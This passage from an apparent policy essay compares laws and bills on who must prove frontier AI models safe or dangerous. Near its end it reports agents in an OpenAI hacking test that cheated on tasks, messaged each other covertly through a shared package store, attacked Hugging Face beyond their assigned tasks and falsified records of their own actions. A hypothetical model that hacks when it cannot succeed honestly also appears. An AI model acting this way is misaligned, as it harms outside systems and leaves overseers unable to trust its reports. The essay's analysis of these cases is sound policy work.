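A hearing would have helped most in testing the evidence. If the government had been required to present Amazon's findings to a neutral judge, Anthropic could have shown that weaker models produced the same results, and independent experts could have said whether that mattered. Officials who fear an imminent attack cannot wait for a hearing, but a law could let them suspend a model for a few days and then require them to justify the suspension. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would give developers a right to a hearing. Hearings do less to prevent capture, because companies will send lawyers far more often than the public will.

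A time limit protects a company from waiting indefinitely for a decision. Lutnick's letter had no end date. What happens when the time runs out matters as much as how long the limit is. Under the 1938 drug law, a drug was allowed if the agency didn't act in time, so a slow or understaffed agency would let dangerous products through. If a missed deadline instead counts as a refusal, the agency can delay without having to defend its decision. Deadlines can also lead to hasty approvals. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later, although the FDA disputed some of their data.

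Courts are the best protection against an official who exceeds the law or punishes a critic, as the order blocking the Pentagon's sanctions suggests. They are less effective in a dispute that lasts 18 days. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued over the export controls on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the controls were lawful. The export control statute also exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules for court review of government agencies. When a court does review such a decision, the government may show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the other side. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may prefer not to sue.

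These remedies do little about excessive caution. The FDA has a detailed statute, hearings, deadlines and judicial review, and the evidence still suggests that it has often been too slow. Regulatory capture has also persisted in agencies with good statutes. Both problems count against prior approval itself, and anyone who proposes it for frontier models should expect them and weigh them against the harm that approval would prevent.

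The worst features of the Fable episode, which were the unpublished evidence, the shifting demands and the lack of a timely appeal, count mainly against approval without a statute. A good statute would also reduce political leverage, though Nixon's threats show that it would not eliminate it. Opponents of licensing can fairly say that the episode confirms their fears about giving officials this power. But the officials took it without a licensing law, ten days after the president had signed an order disclaiming one, so refusing to pass a statute does not guarantee developers the freedom to release their models.

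## Who bears the burden in current laws and bills

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, and the binding American statutes were state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison published on 4 December, identifies three serious federal bills. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who has to persuade whom, and in whether the model stays available in the meantime.

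The table runs from the law most favourable to developers to the bill closest to full prior approval.

| Law or bill | Status, December 2026 | Who must show what | To what standard | To whom | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | The state must justify any limit on computing | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored | A court | Computing goes ahead |
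| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | The developer must disclose its safety plan and its tests | Truthful and complete | The public and state officials; in Illinois also an auditor | The model goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | The Commerce Department must show an imminent risk of catastrophe | A court decides without deference to the department | A federal court | The model goes ahead until the court blocks it |
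| FRONTIER Act (July version) | In committee; revised in November | The Secretary of Commerce must justify an emergency order | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing officer, then federal courts | The model goes ahead unless the Secretary orders a halt |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | The developer must assess and reduce the risks | Under the code, a level of risk the developer has defined as acceptable | The European Commission | The model goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes |
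| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer's model must meet federal standards | Set by the government | Government evaluators and the Secretary | Tests come before use or release |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | The developer must win approval | The regulator's judgement, after independent evaluation | The new regulator | No release without approval |

### A right to compute

In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law. It requires any state government restriction on people's freedom to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts use almost the same words for strict scrutiny, the hardest test they apply to government action. The law therefore puts the burden of persuasion on the state and sets a demanding standard of proof, much as Barnett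 wanted for every rightful exercise of liberty.

Montana's law lists several compelling interests, such as preventing fraud and making the operators of AI-controlled infrastructure plan for risks. The list doesn't include catastrophes from frontier models, but it only gives examples, and a court would surely accept preventing mass death as a compelling interest. A court would find it harder to decide whether a ban was necessary. If mandatory testing would protect the public equally well, Montana could not stop a training run.

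The Right to Compute Act protects computing for "lawful" purposes. If the legislature made unlicensed training a crime, the state could argue that such training no longer had a lawful purpose and so lost the Act's protection. A court would probably reject that reading, because any ban would then escape the Act and the Act would protect nothing. But the Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or write an exception. It is more useful against a state agency or a town council. It has no effect on Congress, because federal law prevails over state law.

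### From SB 1047 to disclosure

California began with a proposal that put most of the burden on developers. Under SB 1047, as State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, a developer would have had to try to make a "positive safety determination" before training a model. This would have required the developer to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, with a margin for error. The developer would have made the determination itself, but would have had to certify it to a state office under penalty of perjury.

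A developer that could not make this safety determination could still train the model, but it had to follow a list of safeguards, including a way to shut the model down. Legislators removed the determination during the summer. The bill they passed required reasonable care and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of how they were used.

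Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. According to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Scott Wiener's office, the group's "trust, but verify" approach shaped SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law also applies to models they haven't released.

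All of these duties fall under the burden of production. A developer breaks the law if it lies about its risks or ignores its own plan, and the state must prove the violation in court. A developer that follows a weak plan can lawfully release a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026, so for a company of that size the fine matters much less than the publicity.

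New York's legislature originally went further than California's SB 53, passing a RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the text with California's. She signed the act that month after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

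Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls it the strongest framework in the country to that point. The law adds independent audits, so a developer must show an outside auditor that it is keeping its promises, though the developer still decides how much to promise.

The three laws fit easily with a presumption of liberty because they don't stop anyone from training or releasing anything. The federal government has still opposed them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration's policy of removing regulation it considers burdensome, which includes a December 2025 executive order on a national framework for AI. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the states kept legislating.

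### Anthropic changes its position

Anthropic supported SB 53, and for a long time its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to start with disclosure too. In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he argued that disclosure would show how serious the risks were, and that lawmakers could then write narrow rules against the dangers that turned out to be real. He wrote that the rules should be strong if the evidence of danger became very strong.

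In June 2026 Amodei concluded that disclosure was no longer enough. He called for mandatory testing and a government power to block models because, he said, the evidence of danger had changed. There was more evidence than a few years earlier. Several developers had been unable to rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from the general public.

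Amodei used a presumption the way it is supposed to work. He began with a default in favour of developers, said roughly what would displace it, and changed his recommendation when he thought that had happened. Sunstein's advice to let the response grow with the evidence leads to the same sequence. But Amodei had not said in January how much evidence would be enough, so someone could look at the same facts and still prefer disclosure without contradicting what he said then. Evidence about a whole class of models also doesn't settle who should have to prove what about a particular model.

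### Anthropic's October draft

Anthropic's representatives privately showed members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

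Outside evaluators would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, but neither the evaluator nor the department could stop the model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

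Judges often defer to an agency's technical findings because the agency has the experts. Without deference, a judge who is unsure whether a model can help build a weapon must decide from the evidence in court, and the department loses if the judge remains in doubt. The model stays available until the judge rules. This protects developers well against political pressure. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic feared rules aimed at itself more than the government's ability to restrain everyone. That fear was understandable after the government forced Fable 5 offline on unpublished evidence.

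The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm that could result from not blocking the model. In terms of the threshold *R* / (*R* + *W*), the draft includes *R*, the harm from a wrongful restriction, but omits *W*, the harm from a wrongful permission. The complaint is fair but somewhat overstated, because a court can reach this step only after finding an imminent risk of disaster, and could hardly ignore that finding when weighing the harms.

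Hashim's other criticisms are harder to answer. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override the state disclosure laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

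A company spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" Anthropic had been advocating since June. Both the bill and those proposals include outside testing and a power to block. Such a power could require a developer to get an official's consent, but the October draft instead requires the official to get a judge's, and it makes the judge hard to convince. The draft would have surprised a reader who took Amodei's June position to mean that developers should have to demonstrate safety. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

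### Halt first, justify later

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It uses nearly the same definition of a catastrophe and also puts the burden of persuasion on the government. It differs mainly in what happens while a decision is pending.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

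1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The provisional order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
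5. The developer can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could therefore lose its model for 135 days on one preliminary determination and one written finding, unless it won at a hearing or in court. Under Anthropic's draft, it would lose nothing until the government had won. The developer wins under either bill if the evidence leaves a judge in doubt, but under the FRONTIER Act a model may first be wrongly restricted for some weeks, so that a dangerous one isn't left available for that time. That seems a sensible trade-off if the danger is imminent, since a court case could easily last longer than an attack.

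The Secretary's burden is also lighter than the word "catastrophic" suggests. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary has to show only that this risk exists, not that the disaster will probably happen. If a 2% chance of such a disaster counts as material, a hearing officer who is quite sure that a model carries that chance could uphold the order. The summary does not define "material" or state how sure the hearing officer must be.

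One part of the definition helps developers. Where the danger is that a model would help someone make a weapon, only assistance "not otherwise publicly available" counts. Anthropic could have used this clause in June, when it argued that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

The emergency power covers development and internal use as well as release, so the Secretary could halt a training run. It would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe, so the government could not cite that risk to impose export controls like those it used in June. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

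Outside emergencies, *The FRONTIER Act* (Trahan's office, 2026) would require developers to produce evidence. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed evaluator with access to unredacted records. Money spent on security and evaluation counts towards the $10 billion, so safety work brings a company slightly closer to the evaluator requirement.

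These evaluators would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Few of the other texts come this close to comparing *R* and *W* directly. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The summary mentions no bar on release for a poor assessment that finds no imminent danger.

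Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision keeps the power to block models and still sets no binding federal safety standards. They do not discuss whether the Secretary would still have to justify an order at the hearing. The July version would have overridden the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois. In a large change, the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so a state could put a heavier burden on developers than Congress does.

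### Europe's divided burden

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the developer to prove more. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception, but the presumption stands unless the developer demonstrates this. The developer has a true burden of persuasion, though only over whether the stricter rules for systemic-risk models apply.

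A developer under those rules must test its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to release the model. The Commission can run its own evaluation and can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order new safeguards against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so at that stage the Commission needs evidence of its own. If a developer refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

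The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter sets out in advance which systemic risks it would accept. It promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks meet that standard, and it sends the Commission's AI Office a report justifying that conclusion. The report resembles a safety case, but the developer chooses the standard and is the first to judge whether it has met it, and the AI Office does not have to agree before the model goes on sale.

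The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still bears the burden of showing the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

### Government testers and government standards

The SAFE AI Act would no longer leave developers to judge whether their own AI is safe. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Maloy said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their AI is widely used (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

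Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three federal bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Those two provisions could lead to different outcomes when the tests are inconclusive. If a standard requires tests to establish that a risk is below some limit, the developer loses. If the Secretary instead has to find that the model is unacceptably dangerous, the developer wins. Much would depend on how the agency worded its standards, and it could shift the burden of proof by rewriting a standard without a vote in Congress.

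The draft also applies earlier in development than the other bills. CAISI, the government's testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how much the developer puts into building them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The case for such limits would have to rest on forecasts, since there would be no finished model to test. Anyone who agrees with Mill that the law needs more than a presumed injury to interfere will find this the hardest part of the bill to accept. Its supporters can reply that if AI systems improve themselves quickly, testing the finished model may be too late.

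The bill would also make developers pay for harm caused by unintended actions that their models take against other people. Developers would then have a reason to be careful even with a model the government had passed, which matters if the testers make a mistake.

Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the president signed it in January 2027, the testing rules would begin in July 2028. Until then, the act would mostly work like the emergency part of the FRONTIER Act, with developers free to proceed unless the government stopped them.

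### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). In September, he had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and said the law should require them everywhere (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill adds a licence, which Hashim and colleagues report would require a new regulator to approve every advanced model before release, based on work by independent evaluators.

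The developer has both burdens under this rule. If the evidence leaves the regulator undecided, the developer cannot release the model. The rule is narrower than a ban on unapproved training, since the approval that Hashim and colleagues describe comes after training and before release. By then, thieves could already have stolen the weights.

The MONITOR Act would change current practice less than its place in the table suggests. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, likewise described the administration's voluntary framework as a "de facto" licensing system. When Conner wrote in October, the framework was still secret and it was unclear which models it covered. Since then, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December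 to hire external safety auditors. Legislators who vote against the MONITOR Act because they oppose licensing may therefore still be left with a form of licensing, but one that has no published standard of proof.

### The state of negotiations

In the autumn, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, led Senate negotiations on a separate bill. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted the bill to let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, whoever accuses a company of carelessness normally has to prove it, while a power to block could put the burden of proof on either the government or the company. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*,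 thought in October that a deal was still a long way off. They also reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and BillTrack50 lists its last action as a referral to committee. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three bills with bipartisan support, and Maloy is its only Republican backer.

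Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control Congress, which improves the prospects of the stricter bills, but President Trump could veto any of them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

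## One frontier training run under four rules

Actual laws combine several rules, so the rules are easier to compare in an imaginary case. Suppose that in January an American company with $10 billion in assets plans a frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It trains the model from April to June, lets its own staff use it in July and August, and wants to offer it to the public through an online service in September.

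In January, nobody knows which of two versions of this story is true. In the safe version, the model never does serious harm. In the dangerous version, it sometimes breaks into other people's computers when it cannot finish a task honestly, and one of these break-ins will eventually shut down hospitals and power stations and do $1 trillion of damage.

The evidence looks the same in both versions for several months. In January the company has forecasts and results from tests on older, smaller models. In May it tests the half-trained model and catches it cheating on a few tasks, which could be an early sign of danger or a harmless quirk. From July it has records of the finished model doing real work for staff, but by then the model can also do damage.

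### Freedom with liability after harm

Under liability after harm, nobody outside the company has to see this evidence before the model goes on sale. The managers look at the May result and decide for themselves whether to investigate. If the model is safe, this rule works very well, because the public gets the model in September and nobody has spent money on applications or hearings.

If the model causes a disaster, the victims can sue afterwards. They normally have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused their losses, though a court can order the company to hand over the May results. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, whatever the industry usually does. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio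 receiver. Few tugs had one, but a receiver cost very little compared with the cargo. An AI developer likewise could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped the same test.

The main purpose of the rule is to prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid one. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when this is enough in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). His answer depends on four things:

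- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do;
- whether the victims would actually sue, which they may not do if the harm is widely spread or hard to trace;
- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell thought that knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, because companies tend to know their own risks best and courts act only when something goes wrong. The other two considerations favour regulation. For frontier AI, the company's inability to pay is by far the most important consideration.

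Suppose the managers put the chance of disaster at 1%, and that they could halve it by spending $500 million on isolating and monitoring the model. The expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the precaution is worth ten times what it costs. But the company cannot lose more than the $10 billion it has. If it had to pay for any harm it caused, however careful it had been, its own expected loss would fall only from $100 million to $50 million, so managers who cared only about money would not spend the $500 million.

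Making the company pay only if it was careless helps a little. If the $500 million precaution counts as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing after a disaster. It therefore saves the full $100 million, which is still much less than the precaution costs.

A company with $900 billion to lose would save $4.5 billion by taking the precaution even under the stricter form of liability, so it would have good reason to take it. But a frontier developer's value consists largely of expected future profits, which might vanish before the victims of a disaster could collect anything. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Most managers are probably better than this calculation suggests, because they also care about their reputations and about not killing people. But a rule that relies on managers being conscientious gives weak protection against those who aren't.

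One proposed solution is compulsory insurance. If the company had to insure against the whole $1 trillion, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it. The company would then have a financial reason to spend the $500 million on the precaution, if it could afford to train the model at all. But no insurer could pay out $1 trillion, and a company that must have insurance before it starts would in effect need an insurer's approval. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability to the maximum insurance available. Victims get paid quickly, but a reactor can do more damage than the insurance covers.

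Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another fix in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). When a small accident shows that a developer was risking a much larger one, Weil would let courts add punitive damages for the larger risk, so that the developer pays while it still exists and has money. Suppose the model breaks into one hospital's computers and does $50 million of damage before someone shuts it down, and a court then takes all of the company's $10 billion. If the $500 million precaution also halves the chance of such a near miss, it pays for itself when that chance is at least 9% without the precaution. Halving a 9% chance saves an expected $450 million (4.5% of $10 billion), on top of the $50 million saved by making the disaster itself less likely.

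American courts would not currently go so far. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The company in this example would pay at most about $500 million in total, so liability for the near miss would add only about $22 million to the value of the precaution. The first serious accident might also be the catastrophe.

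Shavell thought that the best policy often combines liability with regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agrees. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that liability is not enough by itself, but that new safety rules should not weaken it.

### Freedom unless the government justifies a halt

Under this rule the company still goes ahead by default, but the government can stop it at any stage by persuading a judge that the danger is great enough. The rule is much stronger if the company also has a burden of production and must report the cheating it saw in May, because otherwise the government learns of the danger at about the time people are harmed.

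Suppose it does report the cheating. If the government must show that the model is more likely than not dangerous, a few cheated tasks will not persuade the judge, and training continues. In the safe version, that is the right result. In the dangerous version, the government has to wait for better evidence, which may arrive in July, when the finished model starts working for staff. It can then stop the model before its release if it collects that evidence and wins its case before the first serious break-in.

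If the government has to show only a material chance of disaster, it might win in May. The dangerous model would then never be finished, but training of the safe one would also stop until the company could explain the cheating. An emergency power to halt training first and justify it later would have a similar effect for a few weeks.

The proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) resemble a stronger version of this rule. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a procedure designed to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block. He expects judgements about risk to be disputed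 because the science of measuring it is immature, but he would rather have the government make them than leave companies to weigh their own profits against the public's safety.

### No release without approval

If the law requires approval only before release, the company needs no permission until September. The company applies in August, and the agency sees the May results, tests of the finished model, and up to two months of records from internal use. Since the company has the burden of persuasion, the model stays off the market if any doubt remains.

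If the model is safe, the public probably gets it late. The agency may ask for more tests because of the cheating in May, or refuse approval. If the model is dangerous, the public is protected as long as the agency notices the problem or remains in doubt. The company's staff and everyone whose computers the model can reach have no such protection, because internal use began in July and a refusal in September does not end it.

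Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly check whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. OpenAI was free to release the model anyway, and it did. If OpenAI had carried the burden of persuading an agency, the unfinished check alone could have delayed the release, even though nobody had shown that the safeguards were faulty.

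Some people who want much slower AI development think requiring approval before release is the wrong way to achieve it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it has anything to release. A company that fears refusal also has a reason to keep its best models internal, which would lead the public to underestimate what AI can do.

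Westover also thinks that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects that auditors under commercial pressure would approve weak cases, and dangerous models would be sold with official approval. He adds that such a system might instead stop development for too long. One agency could make both mistakes with different models, but correcting for lenient auditors requires a stricter legal standard of proof, which would make excessive delay more likely.

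As a stopgap, Westover suggests forbidding companies from using any model for AI research until it is six months old. Inspectors would only have to check the model's age, so nobody would have to prove that a particular model was safe or dangerous. The drawback is that the rule would delay safe models for as long as dangerous ones.

### No training until safety is shown

Under the strictest rule, the company must make its case in January. It has no trained model to test yet, so it has to rely on forecasts, smaller models and its own procedures.

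Some forecasts about training runs are fairly good. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Suppose a company makes three small runs, each with ten times as much computation as the last, and the part of the loss that a better model could remove is 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64. Each tenfold increase cut that part by a fifth, so if the pattern holds, a run 100 times as large as the biggest of the three should reach about 0.41.

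The company cannot tell from the loss whether the model will break into computers. As Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. Steady progress can also produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the model must get every one right. At 80% reliability per step, it succeeds about 1% of the time, and at 95%, about 36%. A company that had tested only the weaker model could easily conclude that its successor could not carry out such attacks.

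Testing smaller models can reveal habits such as cheating, but some habits may appear only in larger models or become harmful only in more capable ones. The company's procedures are easier to examine in January. Inspectors can check whether thieves could reach the weights, whether the test computers are isolated, and who has the authority to stop the run. Much of the safety case would therefore consist of promises about what the company will do if a later test goes badly.

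An authority could accept those promises in stages, permitting the first tenth of the training and then deciding whether to permit more after looking at tests of the partly trained model. This is a sensible way to soften the rule, because the company can collect evidence that did not exist in January. If the authority demands strong evidence before any training, a safe model will probably never exist, and nobody will learn that it would have been safe. That demand would also prevent the dangerous model from being built, so neither staff nor thieves could use it.

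In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement. The consensus condition sets a very high standard of proof, with scientists in general as the judge. The public support condition goes beyond safety, because the public could refuse superintelligence even if every expert thought it safe. The statement does not describe how a company could apply for an exception.

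Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into practice. The draft appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training above 10²⁴ operations and required approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The imaginary run is 50 times over the limit, so it would be banned whatever evidence of safety the company offered. The company would have to wait for the coalition to change the limit, perhaps for decades.

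Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking the specialized chips that AI training needs. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better methods can make small runs more powerful.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think a 10% chance of extinction is far worse, and they reject licensing because regulators, like companies, do not know how to make superintelligence safe. If neither knows how, that is a strong argument against letting any developer try. But they give only general reasons for thinking developers are not on course to solve the problem, and they say they do not fully defend the claim.

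The table compares the four rules when the law covers the run and no foreign company is close behind.

| Rule | Who has to act | Evidence available then | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | The victims sue after an accident | The damage and the company's records | On sale in September | $1 trillion of damage, of which victims recover at most $10 billion |
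| Freedom unless the government justifies a halt | The government goes to court at any stage | Whatever the company must report | On sale in September, perhaps after a short suspension | Stopped if the government has enough evidence in time |
| No release without approval | The company applies in August | Tests of the finished model and records of internal use | On sale late, or not at all | Probably never on sale, but able to do harm from July |
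| No training until safety is shown | The company applies in January | Forecasts, smaller models and procedures | Probably never trained | Never trained, unless the authority believes a mistaken safety case |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI did roughly what the dangerous model does in this story, on a much smaller scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how it happened. On 8 July, OpenAI started a large internal test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another.

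Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part, although they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

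Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI later said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that for the test it had made both models less likely to refuse hacking requests.

A check at release would have come too late, because the unreleased model had not reached that stage. The other model, GPT-5.6, went on sale on 9 July, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so it had just been through the government's informal review when the agents attacked. A reviewer who looked only at the public version would also have seen a model that refused more hacking requests than the version in the test.

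A government that had to justify a halt would not have done so in time either, because only about three days passed between the first message on the board and the attack. If OpenAI had been required to report the earlier training incidents that METR mentions, the government might have acted on those sooner, but METR did not investigate them or assess how serious they were.

Liability would have applied only after the attack. The damage was small enough for OpenAI to pay for, and a court following Weil's proposal could have treated the attack as a near miss. But OpenAI itself investigated and identified its models as the source. A company that expects enormous punitive damages has a reason to investigate less or say nothing, which is Shavell's problem of harm that is hard to trace.

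An authority reviewing OpenAI's plans before training could hardly have predicted a message board, but it could have asked whether the agents' computers were really isolated. According to METR, the package store's designers had not set out to stop users from communicating through it, so an inspection might have found the gap. The best time to inspect was just before the internal test, when both the model and the arrangements for containing it existed. Rules that apply only before training or only at release would not cover that period.

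The incident also shows a weakness in the evidence that all of these rules would depend on. The agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. A developer could honestly hand over its records to meet its burden of production without knowing that its model had altered some of them.

### Runs that fall below the threshold

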